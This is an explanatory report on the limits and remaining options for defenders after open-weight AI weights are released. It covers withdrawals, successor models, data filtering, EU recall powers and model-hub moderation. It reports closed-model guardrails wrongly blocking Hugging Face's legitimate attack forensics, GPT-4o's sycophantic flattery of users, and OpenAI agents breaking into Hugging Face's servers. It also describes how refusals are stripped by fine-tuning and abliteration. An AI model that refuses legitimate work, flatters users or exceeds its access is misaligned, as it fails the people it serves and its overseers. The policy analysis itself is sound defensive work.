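# What defenders can still do after an AI model's weights are released

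## What can no longer be changed once weights are released?

An AI language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers over trillions of words of text until the model predicts the text well. The weights then determine how the model responds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of the two models at 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on a laptop's drive. Running a model to get output (inference) means loading that file into a chip's memory, turning the user's words into numbers and using the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the calculation. None of these steps needs a connection to the company that trained the model.

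The weights of a hosted model such as Anthropic's Claude stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and users only send requests and receive answers. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every contact with it. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since the developer usually keeps the training data and training code private.

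A developer can open up a model without releasing its weights, for example by letting outside programmers send requests from their own software, or by letting customers adapt a model that the developer still hosts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the decisive boundary at the public download, after which a developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch for misuse or shut the system down. This boundary matters more as open models get stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

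### A rollback that worked and one that could not have

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which it served in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had seen by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

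OpenAI's checks before launch and a trial with a small group of users had mostly looked good, though some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. So the repair depended on what the company could see and do after launch.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b that August. Casper and colleagues count over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that stores and distributes models. If a similar fault had turned up in this model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could train the models to bypass refusals, and that it would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. OpenAI never attempted to roll back this model, so the comparison with the rollback that did happen illustrates the mechanism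 but does not document a failed recall.

Four things go when the file goes out:

- *Patching.* A host can give every user a fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix, but it cannot make anyone install it.
- *Monitoring.* OpenAI states on its help page for gpt-oss that it does not receive the data people send to copies they run themselves. Researchers are working on hidden marks that would let someone trace a modified model back to its source, though a skilled user can get round the current ones.
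- *Banning users.* In September 2026, as CBS News reports, it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said that it had banned and reported the accounts. A weight holder has no account to close.
- *External filters.* Hosts often run separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of harm. A developer can publish such filters together with the weights, but the weight holder can simply leave them switched off. They keep some value all the same, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

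These losses make each other worse. In the September case, Anthropic used what it found through monitoring to decide whom to ban and to strengthen its safeguards. A developer that cannot see misuse has to learn about it from others, and even then it can improve only its next model.

### Why developers release weights anyway

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money study the result and build on it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the benefits into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power over the technology. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so they have a stake in the matter. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records there, and speakers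 of a small language can adapt a model themselves when no large company would do it for them.

Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack. CBS News reports that the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified this work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging that the risks are "real and distinct". Any measure that makes an open model harder to find, run or modify affects defenders and other legitimate users as well as attackers.

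### Why refusals come off more easily than ignorance

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. They mostly do this late, after the model has learned most of what it knows from a huge body of text. This training changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge it would need to comply in the weights.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, can change such a habit. It is also the ordinary way to adapt a model to legal drafting or medical notes, so its use is not suspicious in itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys experiments in which researchers used it to weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues did so with a few adversarial examples, and to some extent even with harmless data. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang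 and colleagues needed about a hundred examples. Those are old models, and developers have since tried to train refusals that withstand tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute still finds that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods.

Abliteration achieves the same result by editing the weights directly to disable the internal pattern associated with refusing. Both methods remove the restraint on knowledge already in the model, without adding any dangerous knowledge.

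To add knowledge that the model never learned, a weight holder has to find the missing material, judge whether it is right and train the model on it. This takes some of the expertise that an attacker hoped to get from the model. Developers filter training data for this reason, which they can do only before release. However, as Tse and colleagues point out, a weight holder can still give the model dangerous documents when using it, and the model may be able to work with them. Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, a developer can make tampering harder but cannot prevent it.

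The work of removing a model's safeguards also has to be done only once. A skilled team can upload the modified model, called a derivative, and people without those skills can download it. Thousands of open text models with disabled safeguards already exist.

### The static-defender claim

According to the static-defender claim, defenders can do nothing more once a model's weights are released, while attackers can keep adapting, so release gives attackers a lasting advantage.

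The strongest form of the argument is that a released model can become more dangerous after its developer has measured the danger, because copies last indefinitely and methods for getting more out of them keep improving, and that later advances in safety do not change the copies already released. For example, anyone can later train a model to produce long chains of reasoning, even if it came out before researchers knew how to do this. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, adds that some capabilities do not become less dangerous with time, and that help with biological weapons will be as deadly in 2035 as it is today. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that guardrails offer open models little or no defence and that nobody can monitor their use. A section heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) states that open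 frontier models are unsafe and "nothing can fix this".

There is a mathematical version of the worry. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) takes its name from games in which one side commits itself first and the other replies with that commitment in view. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible attacks, $\mathcal{C}$ a class of fixed defences, and $D(C)$ the attacks that a defence $C$ covers. Static incompleteness is then the statement

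$$\forall C \in \mathcal{C}, \qquad \mathcal{X} \setminus D(C) \neq \varnothing,$$

or in words, whichever defence one picks from the class, at least one attack gets through. An earlier theorem by Vassilev establishes this for prompts: no fixed checker can catch every prompt that violates a given policy. The refusals in a released file are a fixed defence of this sort, and an attacker can probe them in private for as long as he likes.

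The same paper then considers a defender who learns from each attack. Number the attacks $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and suppose that after round $t$ the defence covers $D_t = \{x_1, \ldots, x_t\}$. Some attack gets through in every round, but attack $x_i$ stops working after round $i$, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones. A proof that every fixed defence has a hole therefore does not prove that defenders must lose ground. This argument assumes that the defender notices each attack, survives it and can still change something. Defenders have little chance to learn this way from an attack that kills a great many people on its first use. After release, the developer can no longer change the released file, but a bank can still revise its payment checks the morning after a fraud.

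The static-defender claim in fact bundles three statements:

- The released file is fixed: nobody can correct or recall the copies that weight holders already have.
- Its developer is powerless: nothing the company does after release reduces the harm.
- Everyone defending against its misuse is powerless: no model hub, cloud company, DNA supplier, bank or software maintainer can do anything that matters either.

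Release by itself guarantees only that the developer can no longer alter other people's copies of the weights, and hardly anyone disputes this. *Public Safety* (2024), an assessment by NTIA, a US government agency, held that nobody can feasibly reverse a release, and OpenAI's model card and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* agree. Anyone who holds the weights can still alter their own copy.

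After release, the developer can still stop offering the file, publish a successor model that draws users away from the old one, or try to enforce its licence. The UK AI Security Institute expects that halting downloads can still slow the spread, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. These are judgements about likely effects. The effects could turn out to be small, but showing that would take evidence beyond the fact that files are easy to copy.

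The claim that everyone is powerless is the strongest of the three statements. It would be true only if nothing but the model's own safeguards stood between its output and harm, which looks doubtful for weapons. NTIA observed that design information may not be the highest barrier, since somebody still needs equipment, materials and skill to make the pathogen or chemical. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

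### The attacker's chain

Security specialists often break an attack into stages. Five stages, or links, are enough to describe the misuse of an open-weight model, and each raises its own questions about what defenders can still do.

| Link | What the attacker needs | Questions it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | A copy from the developer, a model hub or another weight holder | Can a developer withdraw or replace a model? Do removals by hubs reduce access? |
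| Remove the safeguards | Skill and data, or a derivative that someone else has stripped | Do hubs take such derivatives down? Can a licence or a law restrain the people who make and share them? |
| Run the model | Chips with enough memory, owned or rented, and software | How much hardware does misuse take? Could software, hosting companies or chips refuse? |
| Turn output into an act | Materials, money, accounts, practical skill | Does screening DNA orders still work if a model has helped the customer? |
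| Reach a target | A victim or system that is still vulnerable | Can maintainers repair software before the attack comes? Can banks and platforms stop fraud, influence operations and intimate deepfakes where they land? |

Two other questions apply to the whole chain. One is whether time favours the defender or the weight holder. The other is which obstacles still stop an adversary who is willing to spend money and effort to get past them.

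Zhang repeats an old maxim of computer security, that attackers need one successful exploit while defenders must guard against every possible one. This is true when many routes lead to the same harm and the attacker can choose among them. On any single route, the defender has the advantage, because the attacker must complete every step and the defender needs to block only one. If five obstacles each stopped half of the people who tried to get past them, and worked independently, about 3% would get through. The true share would be higher because the obstacles probably aren't independent. Someone who can remove a large model's safeguards and run it is more likely than most to manage the later steps too.

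The chain of steps leading to harm is also longer for some harms than for others. A biological attack requires every step, and the later ones are slow and physical. With sexual imagery of a real person, producing the image nearly completes the act, and the only step left is reaching an audience. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Defenders have far fewer points at which to intervene against this kind of harm.

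## Can a developer withdraw a model or replace it with a safer one?

Most people download an open-weight model from its page on a model hub, either by hand or with software that fetches the files. A developer can withdraw the model by deleting that page or making it private. People and programs can then no longer download it from there, but existing copies keep working. How much withdrawal achieves depends mostly on whether someone with a copy puts it back online, and on how easily newcomers can find that copy.

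### Three models that their developers took down

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of a language model from the French company Mistral. Within hours, Microsoft deleted it from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a site for sharing code. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) relays a press report that Microsoft's internal Deployment Safety Board must approve each model before publication. So Microsoft withdrew the model because the team had missed the test, not because the company had found the model to be dangerous.

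404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the few hours before Microsoft withdrew it and uploaded it again to both sites. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers on its own servers, began offering WizardLM-2 at almost the same moment Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available under another name and published toxicity test results for it.

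Microsoft withdrew its text-to-speech system VibeVoice in response to actual misuse. The system, released on 25 August 2025, could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four voices and imitate a voice from a recording. In a notice of 5 September in *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft said it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It gave no details of the misuse. A timeline kept by volunteers on GitHub (2025) dates the removal to 4 September, while the notes to one of the copies, Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, date it to 5 September, so Microsoft offered the system for ten or eleven days.

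In an earlier wording of its notice, Microsoft (2025) promised to keep the code offline "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody could meet that standard for files that other people already had. The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft disabled the download of the larger of the two models, according to a copy of its documentation in GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, but left the smaller one on Hugging Face, where Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* was still available in August 2026.

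Volunteers preserved the code and had re-uploaded the larger model by 4 September. By 6 September they were announcing unofficial software for fine-tuning the model. One re-upload had about 21,700 monthly downloads in March 2026, according to Hugging Face's *VibeVoice Models*. In August 2026 anyone could still get a converted version, with instructions for cloning a voice, from Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*.

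The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on its original Hugging Face page for nearly two years. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of web images used to build several image generators, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. Stanford also identified this older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the New York company Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, days after the researcher David Evan Harris asked the company why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining. It never cited safety, though that may have been the real reason.

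The removal caused some disruption. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned people whose software still pointed to Runway's page that they would have to use another copy. But by 7 September, nine days after the removal, an unofficial account had put the model back on Hugging Face under nearly the same name. That copy had 3.77 million monthly downloads in April 2025, according to Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, and Hugging Face still counted 2.36 million in November.

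Copies of all three models therefore remained easy to get, whether the developer had taken hours, days or years to act. However, these cases probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is. All three models had enthusiastic users, and the press took an interest in WizardLM-2 because the copies spread. When a developer quietly deletes an obscure model and nobody uploads it again, the press has nothing to report. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of withdrawal's effect, because they leave out people who looked for a model, got an error and gave up, and they can include the same program fetching the same files many times. The fall of more than a third in downloads of the Stable Diffusion copy could be a delayed effect of the removal, but it could just as well be the ordinary decline of an old model.

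Withdrawing a model can probably stop people who would use it only if it were easy to find, but it does little to stop anyone willing to search for a few minutes. It also leaves legitimate users to get their files from strangers and trust that nobody has tampered with them. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, there are several such sources, including Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. A careful user can compare a file's checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with that of the original, if a record of the original still exists.

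A developer can keep the ability to fully withdraw a model by delaying the release of its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions, and Z.AI then released a hosted version. It planned to publish the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If the developer finds a fault during the earlier stages, it can still switch the model off. If Microsoft had noticed at that point that it had not tested WizardLM-2 for toxicity, the omission would have had little consequence.

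### Why a safer successor may subtract nothing

A developer that cannot withdraw an old model might try to draw users away from it by releasing a better one. The main objection is that an attacker can still choose whichever model suits him best from all those anyone has released.

This can be put more precisely. Let $u(m)$ be the usefulness of model $m$ to a particular attacker after he has removed whatever safeguards he can remove, and let $R_t$ be the set of all models whose weights have become public by time $t$. The best he can do is

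$$U_t = \max_{m \in R_t} u(m).$$

Releases add models to $R_t$, and as long as copies survive, nothing removes them, so $U_t$ can rise but cannot fall. If a developer publishes a successor $s$ that is useless for the attacker's purpose, the maximum $U_t$ does not change. The same holds if the developer manages to destroy every copy of its own old model while a rival's equally useful model remains available.

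So far I have left out effort, which matters to most people. If $c(m)$ is the effort this attacker needs to find, modify and run model $m$, he will choose the model with the highest $u(m) - c(m)$, and he will give up if even that is below zero. Withdrawing the old model raises its $c(m)$ for people who do not have a copy. Releasing a successor can raise it too, because old models become harder to run when software stops supporting them and nobody answers questions about them. The increase will be trivial for a group planning a biological attack, but it may be enough to stop a teenager who wanted to make a fake nude of a classmate and would have used whatever an app offered him.

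There are roughly three ways in which a safer successor could then reduce harm:

- Users move to it, so that fewer people build new tools and derivatives on the old model.
- Hosts drop the old model once they have something to offer in its place. What model hubs are willing to remove is a separate matter, but a hosting company loses fewer customers by dropping a model that few of them still want.
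- The old model becomes obsolete. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can hasten this by replacing a model they have pulled with a safer version.

Obsolescence reduces some harms more than others. A synthetic voice that fooled a bank's checks in 2025 may fail the bank's checks in 2028, which would lower the old model's $u(m)$ even though the file has not changed. Instructions for growing a pathogen do not age in this way, which was Mcmurchie's point about biological weapons. People can also find better ways to use old weights, which raises $u(m)$ again.

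In December 2025 Microsoft released a second, smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech. To limit deepfakes, it ships the model with ready-made voices in embedded form. This probably prevents some casual impersonation by people who start with the new model, but anyone who wants to clone a particular person's voice can still download a copy of the August model.

### What happened when Stable Diffusion's users had a choice

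Stable Diffusion 2.0 was a fairer test of replacement. It came out in November 2022, when version 1.5 was only weeks old, and Stability AI presented it as an improvement. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* promised that the new features would be the foundation of countless applications. The new model could make larger images and use the depth of an existing image to compose a new one. Meyer (2022), writing in Fortune, called the gain in quality "a real step-up".

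Version 2.0 was also safer in one respect, because Stability AI trained it on images filtered to remove sexual content, according to Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Out*. The Decoder reported that the release divided the community because Stability AI had removed nude images from the data and prompts naming well-known artists no longer worked as before.

Many users stayed with 1.5. Shortly before its removal in 2024, Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* had about 11,200 likes on Hugging Face. A year later, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1*, the improved version of 2.0, had about 4,000. Likes are a crude measure, since they accumulate over the years and take almost no effort to give, but 2.1 had only about a third as many despite the extra year. Version 1.5 still had 2.36 million monthly downloads in November 2025, three years after its successor was released. Stability AI's own pages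 for the filtered models, 2.0 and 2.1, later disappeared from Hugging Face as well, while copies of the unfiltered 1.5 remained in heavy use.

The filter explains only part of this. Version 2.0 also used a different text encoder, the part that interprets the user's prompt, and many of the complaints concerned artists' styles. By then people had begun to build tools and derivatives around the older model, which made it harder to switch. Still, the users who most wanted sexual imagery had an obvious reason to keep the older model, so replacement works worst on the people whose behaviour the filter was meant to change.

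A hub can encourage other users to switch to a newer model. A Hugging Face employee proposed adding a link to Stable Diffusion 3 on the page for Stability AI's older *stable-diffusion-2*. Adding a link takes little effort and leaves the old files in place for anyone who needs to reproduce earlier work. It would help users who hadn't noticed that a newer model existed.

A more serious problem with replacement is that a successor has to be better than the old model to attract users, and a more capable model is usually more useful to attackers too. If attackers can remove its safeguards, the developer has raised $U_t$ while trying to lower the risk. Whether a successor helps therefore depends a great deal on whether its safeguards last.

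### Refusals last minutes

Google's Gemma models suggest that a safer replacement can fail quickly if its safeguard is a trained refusal. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). By his count, people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads in total.

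These figures come from the toolmaker, who has an interest in making them impressive. But the newspaper tried Heretic itself and removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model then answered a question about lethal doses of ricin that the original had refused to discuss. A version of Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed explained how to disperse chlorine gas in a crowded room. Google responded that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its models thoroughly before launch.

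If Weidmann is right about Gemma 4, people who wanted a Gemma model without refusals could move from the third generation to the fourth an hour and a half after its release. Gemma 4's refusals would still have mattered to people who used the model as Google published it, but those who download versions with the refusals removed would only have got a more capable model.

### Filtered training data lasts longer

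The alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals gets less dangerous information from it. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A quick search for suspicious terms first picked out documents, and a trained classifier then judged which of them to discard.

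The researchers next fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), very roughly the length of two thousand books. By contrast, a few dozen examples can undo trained refusals. According to the UK AI Security Institute, filtering held up more than ten times better than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance in other areas. Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

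O'Brien and colleagues got this result using test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and they did not test whether anyone could build a weapon. Their models were also small by current standards. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much more thorough filtering. A large model might also piece together some of the removed information from the harmless facts that remained. Filtering also does not stop an attacker from supplying the missing documents.

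Other studies from around the same time produced mixed results. Researchers at Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful knowledge while preserving useful abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues in which a form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. These findings are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered or how. Casper and colleagues think that filtering works best when it removes an entire scientific or engineering field, and that it does not give lasting protection against toxic language or for narrow scientific topics. Filtering may not be practical at all for hacking, since attacking and defending software require largely the same knowledge.

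Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raises a different objection in The Irish Times. A model that has never seen dangerous material may be "naive" and fail to notice that someone is using it maliciously. This is a reason to combine filtering with refusals. The objection matters less for a model whose refusals have been stripped out, because it would help the malicious user even if it noticed.

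A developer can quickly add refusals to an existing model but cannot easily remove knowledge from it. Tse and colleagues report that people have defeated leading "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge after training, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. To produce a replacement that lastingly lacks the knowledge, the developer therefore has to train from the beginning, at close to the full cost of a new model. Tse and colleagues mention a possible alternative, which is to train dangerous abilities into separate modules and withhold them at release, but researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

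Even a perfectly filtered successor leaves the older, unfiltered model available, so it cannot make up for the earlier release. Filtering can still keep the next release from raising $U_t$, which matters a lot if that release would otherwise have been the best model an attacker could get.

### What an EU recall order could reach

So far developers have decided for themselves whether to withdraw a model. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider fails to comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

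The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not for models. Withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, while recall aims to get it back from those who already have it, or to disable it. A developer can do both quickly for a model that runs on its own servers. For an open-weight model, it can comply with a withdrawal by deleting its official pages and ending its own hosted service. A full recall would require the cooperation of everyone with a copy, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are.

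An order would thus look much like the withdrawals of VibeVoice or Stable Diffusion 1.5, except that the provider could not refuse to comply. It might also lead reputable companies to drop the model, since few would want to build a product on a model the Commission had ordered off the market. But the order would come late, because the Commission would first have to notice a problem, gather evidence and deal with the provider. Copies of WizardLM-2 were back online within hours of its withdrawal.

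The Commission's power may extend to some people who modify models. Tse and colleagues note that under the EU's rules, anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the modified version. A company that publishes a dangerous derivative could then receive an order too, but an order would probably have little effect on an anonymous uploader outside the EU. The Commission would have far more leverage over a staged release, such as GLM-5.3's, if it acted while the developer still held the only copies.

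## What do model hubs remove, and does removal reduce access?

A model hub can delete any page it hosts, including those of anonymous uploaders whom regulators cannot find, while a developer can delete only its own pages. The largest hub, Hugging Face, holds more than three million models, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. Whether removal there reduces access depends on what the company will remove and how soon the same file or a close substitute becomes available.

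### From upload to ban

Any member of Hugging Face can publish a model. The company's content policy, archived by ConductAtlas as *Hugging Face Content Policy*, puts the first duty on the uploader, who must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that the model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, software from the security firm Protect AI scans uploaded files for malicious code, and users can see the result before they download. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also describes a "Not For All Audiences" label, which warns visitors but does not stop them from downloading the model.

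A gate makes people log in and accept conditions, and the uploader can also choose to approve or reject each request. A demonstration page, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, shows the strict version, in which somebody reviews every request by hand before granting access. Most models have no gate. According to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, anyone can download most of what Hugging Face hosts without creating an account.

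A gate also protects only the page it is on. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that an approved person can upload the weights again to a page without a gate. Any list the original developer keeps of who has its model may then omit people who downloaded it from the new page.

Users can report a model that breaks the rules. Hugging Face prefers uploaders and users to settle disputes between themselves in public discussions, and in Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) it promised to intervene "only when necessary". It then has several sanctions to choose from:

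- It can "unrank" a model, a step that ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) records. This presumably makes the model harder to come across, but anyone who knows its name can still download it.
- It can disable or delete the model, after which the link stops working for everybody.
- It can suspend or close the uploader's account. The uploader then has to start again under another name, without the followers and reputation of the old one.

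Uploaders can challenge a decision by complaining to the company or going to a certified dispute body. A rights holder can send a copyright notice, though whether a model's licence gives grounds for removal is a separate legal question.

### What the policy prohibits and what stays up

The clause closest to covering models modified for attacks restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". According to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, the clause also covers content that attempts to generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to the wording preserved in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

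In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, on the AI news site Transformer, that plenty of others remained. 何 (2026) relays more of Transformer's findings in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. The same uploader still offered models described as unrestricted or abliterated, including another GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account claimed to have successfully tested its version on writing ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

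The policy's wording partly explains this. "Designed to" refers to purpose, and someone who disables a model's refusals without saying why has made a model that will help with a break-in, a crime novel or a security test. The October uploader had stated the purpose on the page. If that was why the model was removed, the next uploader can avoid removal by writing a vaguer description. The keylogger model is harder to reconcile with the policy, because its maker advertised the kind of output the clause names.

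ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can also moderate content outside its listed categories as new risks emerge. So leaving up thousands of models stripped of their safeguards is a choice the company could change.

The gap is clearer for sexual deepfakes. The policy restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes how journalists found many models on the site for making pornography of celebrities and influencers, and sent Hugging Face the links. The company removed some of the models, left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, who had many more models of the same kind on the site. Hugging Face had a clear rule and the links, so difficulty finding violations cannot explain why it left some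 of the reported models up.

### How many stripped models there are

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report republished by WXXI News. The report also cites NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber models stripped of their safeguards by other methods. By July, more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" (after the tool Heretic), according to Stokel-Walker.

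In the most thorough survey, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face in 2025 for names, tags and descriptions containing any of about twenty terms, such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", and collected records for 8,608 repositories (folders that each hold a model's files). The later counts are smaller because their searches were narrower, so the difference does not mean that stripped models have become rarer. All these counts miss stripped models whose uploaders gave them ordinary names.

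To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or instructions for a crime. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. However, a small model that answers every question about explosives may still get the answers wrong.

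The top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of the downloads of these models. Hugging Face could therefore cut off most of the recorded downloads by acting against a small number of accounts, without examining thousands of models one by one.

It is less clear how long the reduction in access would last. WXXI News reports that anyone can make a new stripped model by giving Heretic two lines of instructions. Heretic starts from the developer's official release, which the hub has no reason to delete. Removing the popular derivatives would therefore mainly affect people who can't or won't use Heretic themselves, and their number is unknown.

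### Demos that run on the hub's own servers

Besides downloadable weights, Hugging Face hosts Spaces, small apps that let visitors try a model in the browser. For example, a visitor can upload a photo, describe a change and get back an edited image without downloading any weights. The photo and the request go to Hugging Face's servers, so the company could check both before the model runs and check the result before the visitor sees it. Visitors could not switch off this filter because it would run on the servers, not on their own computers.

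In *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026), the research group AI Forensics examined how people use these apps by investigating the most widely used Spaces and setting up some of its own. It found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, or about 61% of all monitored requests. Women were the targets in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%. The group found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited.

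The group separately tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest in Hugging Face's default order on 25 June 2026. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid harming a real one, and asked for a topless version in one plain sentence, without trying to trick the model. Seven of the top nine models complied.

The percentages cover only the requests that AI Forensics could monitor, which may differ greatly from what people do elsewhere on the site. The test was also small, with one prompt for each of nine models, but it takes little testing to show that a safeguard is missing. A filter that misses an undisguised request is unlikely to catch a disguised one.

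In August, AI Forensics added a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images. The group considers this proof that detection is technically feasible and believes that using it would substantially reduce the harm. Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do with a general-purpose photo editor that fails the test. It could require the app's owner to add a filter, which would keep the app available for other uses.

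If the Spaces were filtered, people could still download the same models. A blocked visitor could run one at home, if he had a suitable computer and the patience to set up the software, or he could look for another site. Many people who want to undress a classmate in a photo lack both the computer and the patience, so filtering the demo would probably stop more of them than deleting one model file would. Companies that sell access to models on their own servers can apply the same kind of filter.

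### Why it is hard to judge a file

A moderator can tell whether a photo breaks the rules by looking at it, but a model has no content of that kind until somebody uses it. Hugging Face argues that moderating models gets harder as they become able to produce more kinds of output.

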